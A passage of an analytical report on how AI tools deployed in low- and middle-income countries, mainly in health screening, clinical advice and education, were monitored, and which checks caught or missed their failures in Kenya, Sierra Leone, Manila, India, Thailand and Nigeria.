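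By November 2026, 33.7 million Kenyans had registered, according to a speech by President William Ruto quoted in allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). Far fewer pay, as Kahenda reports in *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*. Some people may not pay because they distrust the scheme or feel healthy, so the gap doesn't measure how many premiums are too high. But a community health worker in Nairobi told journalists that most of the people she registers, who are among the poorest in the city, are charged 650 shillings a month, which can be a tenth or more of their income.

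### A mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone

The evidence from schools is more encouraging. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District. Half of the classrooms in each school and grade used Gemini, Google's AI model, in a mode that gives guiding questions instead of answers. The others had their usual lessons.

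The teacher remained in charge, introducing the topic, writing the first prompts, putting students in pairs sharing one device, and then leading a class discussion. Teachers were asked to do this in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks.

Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher at the end, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The estimate adjusts for these students having started slightly behind. Without that adjustment, the gain was 0.22, which chance could explain. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

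Stronger students benefited most, which fits Toyama's argument that technology amplifies existing capacity. The trial's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below.

The tutor also failed to help one of the two grades. An appendix table shows that seventh-grade students with Gemini scored 0.08 standard deviations lower than those without it, while eighth-grade students gained about 0.35. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so a few unusual classes could have affected the result. Poor reading probably doesn't explain the difference between the grades. One teacher described students who struggled to read calling for help "from all angles", but students with low reading scores benefited about as much as the others.

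A school that adopted the tutor on its own would have less help than these schools did. EducAid, a British-registered charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, placed a monitor in each school to charge the devices and fix faults. Nine of the teachers interviewed afterwards mentioned trouble with the internet or electricity, and one said the connection usually failed until the monitor stepped in. This kind of support can make a pilot look better than the service that follows it.

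Google also replaced the model during the trial. Students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, so the result can't be attributed to either version alone. Google and Fab AI kept the normal update schedule because schools outside a trial would get the updates too.

### Who notices an error, and how soon?

| Error | Who is likely to notice first | When |
|---|---|---|
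| A crop app calls a diseased plant healthy | The farmer | When symptoms spread, or at harvest |
| An aid model rejects a poor household | Researchers | When they survey people the model rejected |
| A premium formula overcharges a poor household | The household | At once, but without learning why |
| A premium formula undercharges a rich household | An auditor | When someone compares estimates with real incomes |
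| An AI tutor adds nothing to a class's progress | An examiner | When a similar class without the tutor takes the same test |
| X-ray software clears a patient with tuberculosis | A laboratory | When someone tests patients the software cleared |

The farmer has the best chance of discovering the app's mistake without outside help, but that chance is limited. The untrained farmers in the Tanzanian study often mistook brown streak disease for a healthy leaf. The disease also rots the roots, which a farmer can see only by pulling up the plant. Even specialists judging by eye missed nine of 44 plants in which a laboratory found the brown streak viruses. By harvest, a farmer who trusted the app may already have used cuttings from an infected plant to start the next crop.

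In Togo, a family that received no money had no practical way to learn whether the model had scored it wrongly, because the score depended on a complicated mix of calling habits. Aiken and colleagues could count the wrongly excluded because they surveyed people regardless of whether the programme had paid them. Checking only recipients, a form of partial verification, would have found people who didn't need the money but none of those who needed it and were refused.

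Teachers in Sierra Leone were poorly placed to notice the grade 7 result, even though they saw their students every day. In every focus group they described students' excitement about the tutor, which is easier to see than a small difference in test scores. Without the comparison classrooms, the tutor would probably have looked like a success in grade 7.

Kenyans could see their premiums immediately, and many complained on social media. The government's choice to tolerate overcharging depended on people being able to appeal. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while pregnant and appealed through the automated line. The system refused her appeal without giving a reason.

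Visible errors can at least become a political issue. In July 2026, Ruto announced plans to abandon a means-tested model for funding university students, and a senator urged him to drop the new health scheme for the same reasons, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). But complaints about individual bills could not show that the formula overcharged the poor as a group. To test that, the journalists needed the list of variables. The authority released it in November 2025, after Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to respond, when the formula had already been setting premiums for 13 months.

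## Which monitoring practices caught failures?

An organisation that runs an AI system can check it much sooner than the journalists in Kenya could check the premium formula, because it already has the outputs and can usually change the settings. Published accounts of these checks suggest that some failures are far easier to catch than others. A tuberculosis project in Manila found within two weeks that its software was sending too many people for tests, but it never had a good way to count the cases the software missed.

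### Adjusting a threshold in Manila

In 2022 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) began screening people for tuberculosis from a truck with an X-ray machine in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila where a third of residents live in extreme poverty. That autumn it added version 7 of CAD4TB, the software whose updates change its scoring scale. Anyone whose X-ray scored above a threshold, or who had symptoms such as a long-lasting cough, gave sputum for a laboratory test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* explains how the project chose its threshold and then changed it twice.

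The team first ran the software on 641 X-rays from the months before. Radiologists on the truck had sent 224 of the people X-rayed, or 35%, for tests. The 224th highest score was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have referred the same number of people as the radiologists had, though not necessarily the same people. The team hoped that a familiar workload would help staff accept the software. The team set the starting threshold slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

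The laboratory could handle 30 of the software's referrals a day, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of the people screened. After two weeks it had referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. A threshold of 28 would have referred 29 of the same people, so the team switched to 28. A difference of four referrals could easily be chance, but the rate then stayed between 32% and 34% for months, just under the limit.

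| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Tests that found tuberculosis | Cases per 100 people screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 33 (37.5%) | 2 of 32 (6%) | 2.3 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 2,608 (32.6%) | 392 of 2,585 (15.2%) | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 1,396 (24.7%) | 239 of 1,377 (17.4%) | 4.2 |

(The project reports 633 cases among 14,739 people. The cases match the table, but the rows add up to 999 fewer people.)

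The team based the second change on test results as well as referral counts. After nearly eight months, it found that only 1.5% of tests on people who scored 28 to 31 had detected tuberculosis. It calculated that a threshold of 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of 340 known cases, or one missed case for every 57 tests avoided. Staff had at first resisted making the screening less sensitive, but these figures helped persuade them.

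By the same calculation, the supplier's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. The project avoided this failure, the worst one described here, by testing the software on local X-rays before launch.

Besides a spreadsheet, the calibration required staff training and more laboratory capacity. Two MSF specialists trained at the supplier's headquarters in the Netherlands and then spent three weeks teaching staff in Tondo. MSF also bought two more testing machines and hired a technician for each, so the project could use a lower threshold than the laboratory could otherwise have handled. The World Health Organization publishes a more rigorous method, but it requires a full research study, which the Manila team thought impractical for some programmes.

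With this method, a project can measure how many cases it would miss by raising its threshold, but not how many more it would find by lowering it. The team knew about the seven cases between 28 and 31 only because it had been testing everyone in that range. Below the threshold, it tested people only if they had symptoms or a radiologist disagreed with the software. While the threshold was 28, the software did not refer 5,386 people. If 0.5% of them had tuberculosis, the software missed 27 cases and caught 94% of the total. If the share was 1.5%, the same as just above the threshold, it missed 81 and caught 83%. Sicker people tend to score higher, so 1.5% is probably too high, but the project's data aren't enough to determine the true share.

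The figures after the last change are also ambiguous. Losing seven cases in 340 should have lowered the yield from 4.9 to 4.8 cases per 100 people, but it fell to 4.2. The difference could be chance, or the truck may have visited healthier neighbourhoods. A fault that made diseased lungs look clearer would also have lowered the yield, and referral counts and positive tests alone could not have distinguished such a fault from less disease among the people screened. Radiologists provided some protection because they could refer a patient despite a low score. One staff member, who rated their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100, said that some images it cleared plainly showed something.

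### Regrading a sample at Aravind Eye Hospital

To find missed cases, someone has to check patients the system cleared. Google's eye-screening model has screened more than 600,000 people with Aravind Eye Hospital in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. About once a quarter, researchers randomly selected roughly 400 of the images the model had processed, at Aravind and elsewhere, and three US ophthalmologists graded each one. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 4,537 Aravind patients, under 1% of those screened, from 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023.

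The model detected 97.0% of severe or proliferative retinopathy, the stages most likely to cause blindness, and correctly ruled it out in 96.4% of the other patients. It graded the cases it missed as moderate, which still triggered a referral. It failed to refer 3.7% of cases in a broader group that included macular oedema.

The regrading therefore mostly confirmed that the model worked. Its strictness about image quality came closest to a fault. It rejected 20.9% of the images, while the ophthalmologists considered only 13.1% ungradable. If the same gap applied to all 600,000 patients, the model rejected about 46,000 more images than the ophthalmologists would have. It rejected a third of images from people over 60 and 15% from younger people. Brant and colleagues note that an institution could adjust the quality setting, but they don't describe any change made because of the results.

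The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because the analysis included only images on which all three graders reached agreement, and images that specialists disagree on are likely to be hard for a model too. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, so the check was not fully independent of the developer.

Sampling on this scale would also be slow to reveal a decline. The sample contained 146 severe cases over four and a half years, or about eight a quarter. If the model's sensitivity suddenly fell from 97% to 80%, the graders would still find no more than one missed case in about half of all quarters. A single miss would be weak evidence of a decline, because even a sound model would miss at least one of the eight cases in about a fifth of quarters. A faulty camera at a single site would be even harder to notice, since each site contributed about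 100 images and three severe cases in the whole period. The pooled results are good evidence about the service as a whole, but provide little evidence about whether any one rural centre was getting worse.

Even this check required more than 13,600 expert readings. Brant and colleagues call the process costly but recommend that all companies publish such figures. To their knowledge, this was the first large report of its kind for any approved AI product in eye care, and it came seven years after the first such product reached the American market.

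### Reading every image twice in Thailand

A programme can avoid the limits of a small sample through over-reading, in which a specialist reads every image after the model does. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues used it as a safety measure in their trial of the Google model at nine primary care sites in Thailand. The model gave 7,651 patients results on the spot between December 2018 and March 2020, and regional retina specialists over-read each image.

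A separate panel then judged both the model and the over-readers. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the trial, describes the panel as three US retina specialists. For sight-threatening disease, the model's sensitivity was 91.4% and the over-readers' was 84.8%, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% for the model and 95.5% for the over-readers.

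A checker who misses more cases than the system can still improve safety, but only under the right rule for resolving disagreements. The table shows the share of patients with sight-threatening disease who would reach a hospital under each of four rules. It covers two extremes, one in which the model and the specialist make unrelated mistakes and one in which the specialist misses every case the model misses, plus some others.

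| What triggers a referral | Unrelated mistakes | Fully overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A flag from the model, whatever the specialist thinks | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| A flag from the specialist, whatever the model's result | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| A flag from either | 98.7% | 91.4% |
| A flag from both | 77.5% | 84.8% |

Giving the specialist the final word would have made this service less sensitive than the model alone. Referring every patient flagged by either the model or the specialist would miss fewer sick patients, but if their mistakes were unrelated, it would nearly double the false alarms, from 4.6% to 8.9% of healthy patients. In practice, their mistakes probably overlap partly, because faint signs of disease are hard for both to detect. They would overlap more if specialists saw the model's answer first and tended to agree with it.

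Over-reading is also an unreliable measure of the model's accuracy. Among 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the specialists would miss about 15. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, it would catch 14 of those 15, and an auditor who treated the specialists' grades as correct would count all 14 as false alarms. The Thai team could tell that the model outperformed the specialists only because the team also had the panel's grades.

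Over-reading works much better as an alarm. Suppose a worn camera lowered the model's sensitivity from 91% to 60%. If the over-readers' mistakes were unrelated to the model's, then for every 100 patients with the disease, the number they found among cases the model had cleared would rise from about seven to about 34. They would miss some cases themselves, but the increase would still be obvious. Over-reading can't catch a fault that hides the disease from both the model and the readers, such as a camera that fails to record a bleeding vessel.

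Over-reading, however, takes up the time of the specialists the software was supposed to relieve. If Thailand met its screening target, each of its 200 or so retinal specialists would have to over-read images from 13,500 patients a year, or 54 every working day. Yuan and Lee point out that the national programme ordinarily relies on graders who are not retina specialists. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared those graders with the model on 25,326 images from the programme. The graders caught 74% of cases that needed a referral, and the model caught 97%. Graders who could overrule the model might therefore send home many patients it had correctly flagged, although they could still raise the alarm if it suddenly failed.

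### Auditing AI Consult's advice in Kenya

Reviewers of a language model's advice first have to decide what counts as harmful, whereas an eye photograph has a fairly definite right answer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the first version of AI Consult, which Penda Health's clinicians opened by pressing a button. They used it in 36,670 of 78,366 visits between July and September 2024. Thirty Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from a random sample of those in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed kind of advice. The physicians saw the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

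Fifty responses (3.4%) contained invented or clinically inaccurate content. Some errors came from local shorthand. For example, the model expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when it meant "fair general condition". It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A developer could fix many such errors with a list of abbreviations and a note about altitude.

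The physicians judged 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, 37 of them seriously. Inappropriate drugs were the most common problem, followed by failure to mention a dangerous possible diagnosis. In 67 of the 115 cases, the clinician's final notes included some or all of this advice. Penda's quality team then checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient injured by the advice.

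The clinicians' own notes were riskier. Before any advice, 547 of the records (37%) contained a safety concern, and the model's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of them. Agweyu and colleagues point out that clinicians acted on 22% of the chances to make care safer but followed 58% of the harmful advice. This contrast may be partly an artefact, because much of the advice rated seriously harmful endorsed a mistake already in the notes. A clinician could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing a plan.

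The ratings depended heavily on the rater, and one physician accounted for ten of the 37 serious concerns. All the physicians had passed a test on 30 practice records, which required them to come close to answers agreed by four senior physicians. Two of those four worked for Penda, so the answers used to test the panel were only partly independent of the organisation it was auditing.

Penda's quality team had given more favorable ratings in an earlier audit. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the team scored 99 randomly chosen responses from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 of them a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and rated none unsafe. If 7.8% of all responses had been harmful, a team applying the same standard as the later panel would have had about a one in 3,000 chance of finding none. If the true rate was 2.5%, the later panel's figure for serious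 concerns, the chance rises to 8%. Penda's team may therefore have missed only minor problems, or it may have been too involved with the tool to notice its faults.

But the lenient audit probably did more to change the tool. Reviewers noticed that clinicians often ignored correct advice, and Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background of every visit. The stricter audit came too late to influence that decision. Penda advertised for the outside reviewers on 30 January 2025, four months after the last of the visits and the same day its study of the replacement began. The stricter audit's findings could not protect patients treated with the version under review, but they can still help people writing instructions for later versions.

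The price of using a language model is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check whether its advice is safe. Generating the 1,469 pieces of advice cost $7.81, but reviewing them took 30 physicians about 270 hours in total, assuming ten minutes per record. They read about 1,600 records in all because a second physician checked one in ten.

### Running a system before anyone relies on it

In a silent trial, a clinic connects the software to its real records and equipment but keeps the outputs from affecting care. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) describes how, before a wrong output can hurt anyone, such a trial can measure local performance, help choose a threshold and test whether the software fits existing systems.

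Penda, which works in a lower-income country, ran its model silently alongside the launch instead of before it. In the first study of the new AI Consult, the model silently checked the notes of clinicians who did not have the tool. By comparing them with clinicians who did, Penda could tell that the alerts at first hardly changed what clinicians did, and later that faster software and coaching had helped. Without the silent checks, Penda would not have known how often clinicians corrected the same problems unprompted, so it would have had trouble telling useful alerts from useless ones.

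Before the Punjab eye-screening project launched in Moga, Duggal and colleagues spent two weeks testing the camera and software together at an eye centre and a district hospital. They found connectivity problems, slow results and missing patient details. The team then improved the internet connection, made some fields compulsory and moved data storage to a government server in India. The Manila project's trial run needed only 641 old X-rays to show that the supplier's threshold would be far too high.

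A full silent trial requires more resources. *The silent trial*, which draws on experience with a model for detecting blocked kidneys on ultrasound, advises hospitals to have enough patients, AI expertise, data storage and a senior clinician who can secure funding. Many rural clinics have none of these. A silent trial also doesn't establish which patients have the disease. If the invented clinic ran its tuberculosis model silently for three months, it would learn how often the internet failed and how many people the model would refer, but not how many cases the model missed, unless everyone gave sputum for testing. It also wouldn't learn how nurses react to false alarms, because they wouldn't see the model's output.

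### Practices from the other field studies

Four more practices come from cases described in earlier sections:

| Practice | What people measured | What they caught | What changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation in clinics (Beede and colleagues, Thailand) | Google researchers watched screenings and interviewed nurses | Slow uploads, rejected images and needless journeys | Specialists reviewed ungradable images, and automatic referral ended | Regular visits to 11 clinics over eight months |
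| Local testing before purchase (Duggal and colleagues, Chandigarh area) | Human graders checked several products on the same 500 eyes | Specificity as low as 14%, and poor results from an FDA-approved product | The team chose the best product, and its developers adapted it | Four months of testing, then four months of changes |
| Expert review of field images (Koot and colleagues, Bangladesh and Uganda) | Six gynaecologists reviewed images from 285 women | Results for 38 unusable images, and many false alarms | Midwives had more training, and the researchers proposed a "retake" light | Specialists' time |
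| Monthly agreement checks (Duggal and colleagues, Punjab) | Two graders read every image, and a specialist settled disagreements | No agreement beyond chance in the first month | The optometrist took better photographs, and agreement rose | Grading all 686 eyes |

Of the four practices, observation can catch the widest range of problems, because visitors can notice things nobody thought to measure. Local testing prevented the most harm relative to its cost, because it kept an unsuitable product out of the health centre. Only expert review of images revealed that SAKHI tended to give normal results for unreadable images.

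It is harder to tell whether the monthly checks helped, because the optometrist was also gaining experience and might have improved just as fast without them. The team also swapped sensitivity and specificity in its published results despite having a specialist's grade for every disputed image, so good reference grades don't remove the need to check the analysis.

### What do the successful practices share?

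To catch failures, a monitoring practice may need both a source of truth independent of the system and someone with the power to change the system or how people use it. The Manila project's second adjustment had both, because the laboratory tested sputum regardless of the score and the team that saw the results could set a new threshold. Local testing in Chandigarh also had both, because the graders worked independently of the companies and the researchers could refuse a product.

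Other monitoring practices caught failures without an independent check of whether the AI was right. When the Manila team raised its threshold from 25 to 28, it knew only how many people the software had referred and how many samples the laboratory could take. The researchers in the Thai clinics could see that patients were waiting for an upload without knowing who had eye disease. Penda counted the model's red alerts and discovered that clinicians were ignoring them, although some of those alerts may have been wrong.

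The suggestion therefore holds mainly for accuracy errors. To catch those, a programme needs the correct diagnosis for at least some of the patients the system cleared, as the Aravind team had. Catching a workflow mismatch is usually cheaper, but it requires someone to watch the work or count what happens at each step.

The evidence better supports the requirement for someone with the power to act, but that requirement needs a time limit. Penda had full control over AI Consult, but the version examined in the stricter audit was no longer in use, so the audit came too late to improve it. Changing a threshold is quick, as it was in Manila, but retraining a model takes longer, so a programme may need a temporary fallback, such as sending every patient for the laboratory test until the model is fixed.

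These conclusions rest on a small and probably unusual set of cases. Programmes that monitor well are more likely to publish, and every project here had research staff, a large technology company or an international charity behind it. That support may explain the successes, rather than the monitoring practices themselves. Nobody has compared similar clinics with and without a particular check, so the cases show how a practice caught a problem but not how often it would do so elsewhere.

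A rough calculation for the invented rural clinic shows how a cheap check and an expensive one could work together. Suppose 200 people a month come for an X-ray, and ten of them have tuberculosis. When the detector works properly, the model flags 50 people, including nine of the ten with tuberculosis. When the detector starts to fail, the model flags 35 people, including only six of the ten.

A nurse who tallied referrals would have good reason to worry after a month or two, because with a sound detector the total would fall to 35 or below only about one month in a hundred. She couldn't tell from the tally whether the detector was failing or fewer sick people were coming. To find out, the clinic could test the sputum of all 165 people the model cleared the next month. It would find about four cases if the detector was failing, or one if it was sound. That month of testing would use more than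 three times the clinic's normal supply of tests.

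## Which checks missed failures, and why?

Few clinics can use more than three months' supply of sputum tests to check whether their software is missing patients. It is much cheaper to ask staff whether a tool helps, have experts read the notes, trust clinicians to reject bad advice, count the cases found or wait for complaints, but all of these can miss serious failures. Checks before launch can miss them too. SAKHI scored about 98% in cross-validation before it flagged so many healthy women in the field, and the eye-screening product that dropped out of the Indian comparison had US approval.

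Researchers in Kano, Nigeria, used several checks on the same consultations and got conflicting results. A programme that uses only one check can't tell whether another would have given a different result.

### The same consultations, judged several ways

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model that gives health workers a second opinion. The study covered 660 visits to two private clinics between 30 January and 26 May 2025. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and may be the main source of care in rural public clinics. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and drugs. The model then returned comments on the plan, and the health worker could revise it or leave it alone. The model was GPT-4, according to Sautmann,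 Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

A physician examined the same patient from scratch and decided on the treatment, so neither version of the health worker's plan affected the patient's care. Research staff then offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms. Once the results were available, the physician rated both plans without knowing which one had been revised. Later, academic doctors in Kano read the notes of 59 patients and rated the same pairs of plans, with two doctors for each patient.

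| Who or what judged the tool | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers, after each visit | 642 | The tool helped them give better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors, from the notes | 59 | 16 percentage points fewer plans with an error |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | The same 59 | 4 points fewer, which could be chance |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 450 | 1 point fewer, which could be chance |
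| Laboratory tests | 354 to 575, depending on the condition | Fewer negative malaria tests, more negative tests for the other two conditions, and almost no change in cases found |

The 450 patients exclude those from the first weeks, when a software error always showed physicians the original plan first. With 450 patients, the ratings are precise enough that a fall of more than about four points is unlikely. There was plenty of room for a larger fall, because the physicians found something wrong with 64% of the original plans.

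The physicians did see small changes. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, and the share that left out needed instructions for the patient fell by about as much. But the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

### Why were the health workers so satisfied?

The health workers took the tool seriously. They changed the drugs in 54% of plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. When they left the study, all who answered said they would like to use it in future.

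Health workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, or about three in total. Yet when they left, ten of 18 (56%) said that it had made errors. The percentages differ partly because each health worker saw about 31 patients, and noticing one mistake was enough to say that the model made errors. But if each of those ten had reported just one mistake, there would have been ten reports instead of about three. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that health workers may have kept quiet because they had to write an explanation for any error they reported.

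The errors that nobody noticed are a bigger problem. A health worker can't judge whether the tool improved a patient's care without knowing what was wrong with the patient. If she accepts a mistaken suggestion, she usually believes it is right, so she will count it as help. In Kano, the health workers also didn't treat the patients, so they had no chance to see a plan fail.

### Why did the doctors disagree?

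The academic doctors, who had no contact with the tool or the patients, preferred the revised plans by a wide margin. The on-site physicians showed no clear preference in the same 59 cases. The two groups also disagreed about whether a plan would cause short-term harm, with their judgments matching barely more often than expected by chance.

The 59 cases were not typical, because the researchers chose those in which the physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had given the two plans very different ratings. The improvement that the academic doctors saw therefore can't be applied to all 660 visits. The selection doesn't explain why the two groups disagreed, since both rated plans for the same patients. If anything, it should have made the physicians' ratings more favourable to the revised plans, because some original plans will have received a very bad rating partly by chance,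 and the revised versions would tend to look better beside them.

Chance may explain some of the gap between the groups. With only 59 patients, the physicians' ratings are compatible with a change in the share of plans with errors anywhere from a 13 percentage point decrease to a 6 point increase. The difference in which plan each group preferred is harder to attribute to chance.

When Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the cases by hand, the disagreement seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. For example, one patient had a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107, and the health worker planned to give naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure further. The model's advice to measure the pressure again and treat it before starting naproxen looks like an obvious improvement.

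Abaluck and colleagues offer several explanations for the physicians' less favorable view. The academic doctors had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, so they may have understood the long-term risks better. The physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that the treatment would work or that the patients cared about it. They may also have thought that lowering the blood pressure would not help the complaint that brought the patient in.

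The instructions given to the model partly support the last two explanations. The model was told that high blood pressure was a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease, and that patients rarely come back. Blood pressure tablets work only if people keep taking them, so a physician at such a clinic might reasonably expect little from a first prescription. But untreated high blood pressure causes strokes years later, and a physician with a full waiting room may give that risk too little weight. Finding out which group was right would require following the patients for years.

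The argument for trusting the physicians more is that they knew more than someone reading only the notes. A reader can check whether a plan fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the health worker asked about the right ones. If she never asked a tired woman about heavy bleeding, the notes may be consistent and still miss the cause of the woman's anaemia. Chart review may therefore favour language models, which are good at making notes consistent.

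This explanation is weakened by a further test, in which the researchers had GPT-5 rate the harm from each plan in place of the physicians. Without seeing the patients, it also found no significant improvement across the 450 cases. The contrast in Kano may therefore owe more to the unusual sample and to blood pressure than to a general flaw in reading notes, but it is still a reason for caution about other studies. At Penda, reviewers preferred the notes of officers who had AI Consult, but patients did not clearly recover more often. *Evaluating frontline health workers responses to patient inquiries* (2025), another Nigerian study, found that ChatGPT helped 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers give better answers to health questions, but it too relied on ratings of the answers.

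### What the laboratory found

Laboratory tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. The table covers patients whose test results the researchers had, and a case counts as caught if the plan included the right test.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Caught by the original plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Caught by the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
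| Caught by the physician | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Tests for patients without it, original plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tests for patients without it, revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |

Cutting malaria tests made sense because the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. The revised plans missed only one malaria case, because of a misunderstanding. The model had advised confirming a positive test before treating the patient, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

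For anaemia, the feedback led to 27 more tests, one of which was positive. Since 11% of the adults had anaemia, testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. This result gives no evidence that the model's feedback was better than random testing at finding cases, though the sample is too small to prove that it was worse.

The physicians caught only four of the 49 patients with anaemia, so they were a poor reference standard for this condition. An auditor who treated their decisions as correct would have penalised a health worker for ordering most of the tests that could have found the other 45. Neither the physicians' ratings nor the laboratory results showed much benefit, and this agreement is more convincing because the two measures have different weaknesses.

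In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries. That is a broad conclusion from a study of one prototype, built on a model that is now old, in two clinics with better staffing than most. The result about the checks should remain valid for longer. A ministry that had only surveyed the staff, or only had the notes of those 59 patients reviewed, would have had good reason to buy the tool.

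### Can clinicians catch wrong advice?

Developers often describe an AI tool as safe because a person makes the final decision, which makes every clinician a check on the software. In Kano, the researchers trained the health workers to expect mistakes and to accept only advice they agreed with.

The model made about 3.8 recommendations per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort them by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Out of every 100 recommendations, 53 would have brought it closer, 35 would have moved it further away and 12 were unclear. The health workers followed 34 of the 100, of which 20 moved the plan closer, 12 moved it further away and two were unclear. Picking 34 at random would have given about 18, 12 and four, so the health workers' judgement led them to follow about two more useful recommendations per 100 than chance would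 have.

This calculation assumes the physician's plan was correct, which wasn't always true, and it depends on GPT-5's sorting. Poor notes explain only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the health workers' record of each patient's symptoms with the physicians', the model's advice about tests improved. However, the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

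More highly trained people also accept bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the suggestions for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

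Physicians offered error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (range 8 to 20). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors lowered scores by this much even though some physicians never looked at them.

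The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it measured the harm of bad advice only relative to good advice. It doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. Real tools also make serious errors in far fewer than half of cases. That reduces the total harm but may make each error harder to catch, because people tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

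Having the software explain its recommendations does not always prevent clinicians from being misled by them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. People can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. The paper describes another trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than those with ordinary reference material, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

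Two studies seem to disagree about how often AI misleads pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated how much of a sample was tumour, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important cut-off, wrongly in 38 cases and rightly in 29. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of a lung cancer system, readers became less accurate after using the AI in only 0.6% of 5,264 readings, and they adopted a wrong answer from the system in just 12.

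The harm rate in the second result was low partly because the lung system was wrong only 120 times. It misled readers in about one in ten of those cases. If the same system were wrong 20% of the time in a new hospital, and its errors misled readers at the same rate, the share of readings harmed in this way would rise from 0.2% to 2%. Human review therefore offers the least protection where distribution shift has made the software worse. A nurse who can't read X-rays would probably catch fewer errors than a specialist.

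### The patients nobody tests

When clinicians can't recognise an error, a programme has to find it by testing patients. Most screening programmes use software to avoid laboratory tests, so they mainly test the people it flagged. This practice, called partial verification, hides the cases the software missed.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) have tuberculosis. The software catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people. Then its sensitivity, the share of cases it catches, falls to 70%. The table compares this drop with a situation in which both rates stay at their original levels but the disease becomes rarer.

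| | Before | The software gets worse | The disease gets rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Cases found | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| False alarms | 990 | 990 | 992 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8.3% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Cases missed | 10 | 30 | 8 |

A manager can count everything in the table except the first and last rows. The figures she can see are nearly the same in both scenarios, so even more careful bookkeeping wouldn't help her distinguish a programme that is succeeding from one that is missing three times as many patients. The falling yield in Manila was hard to interpret for the same reason.

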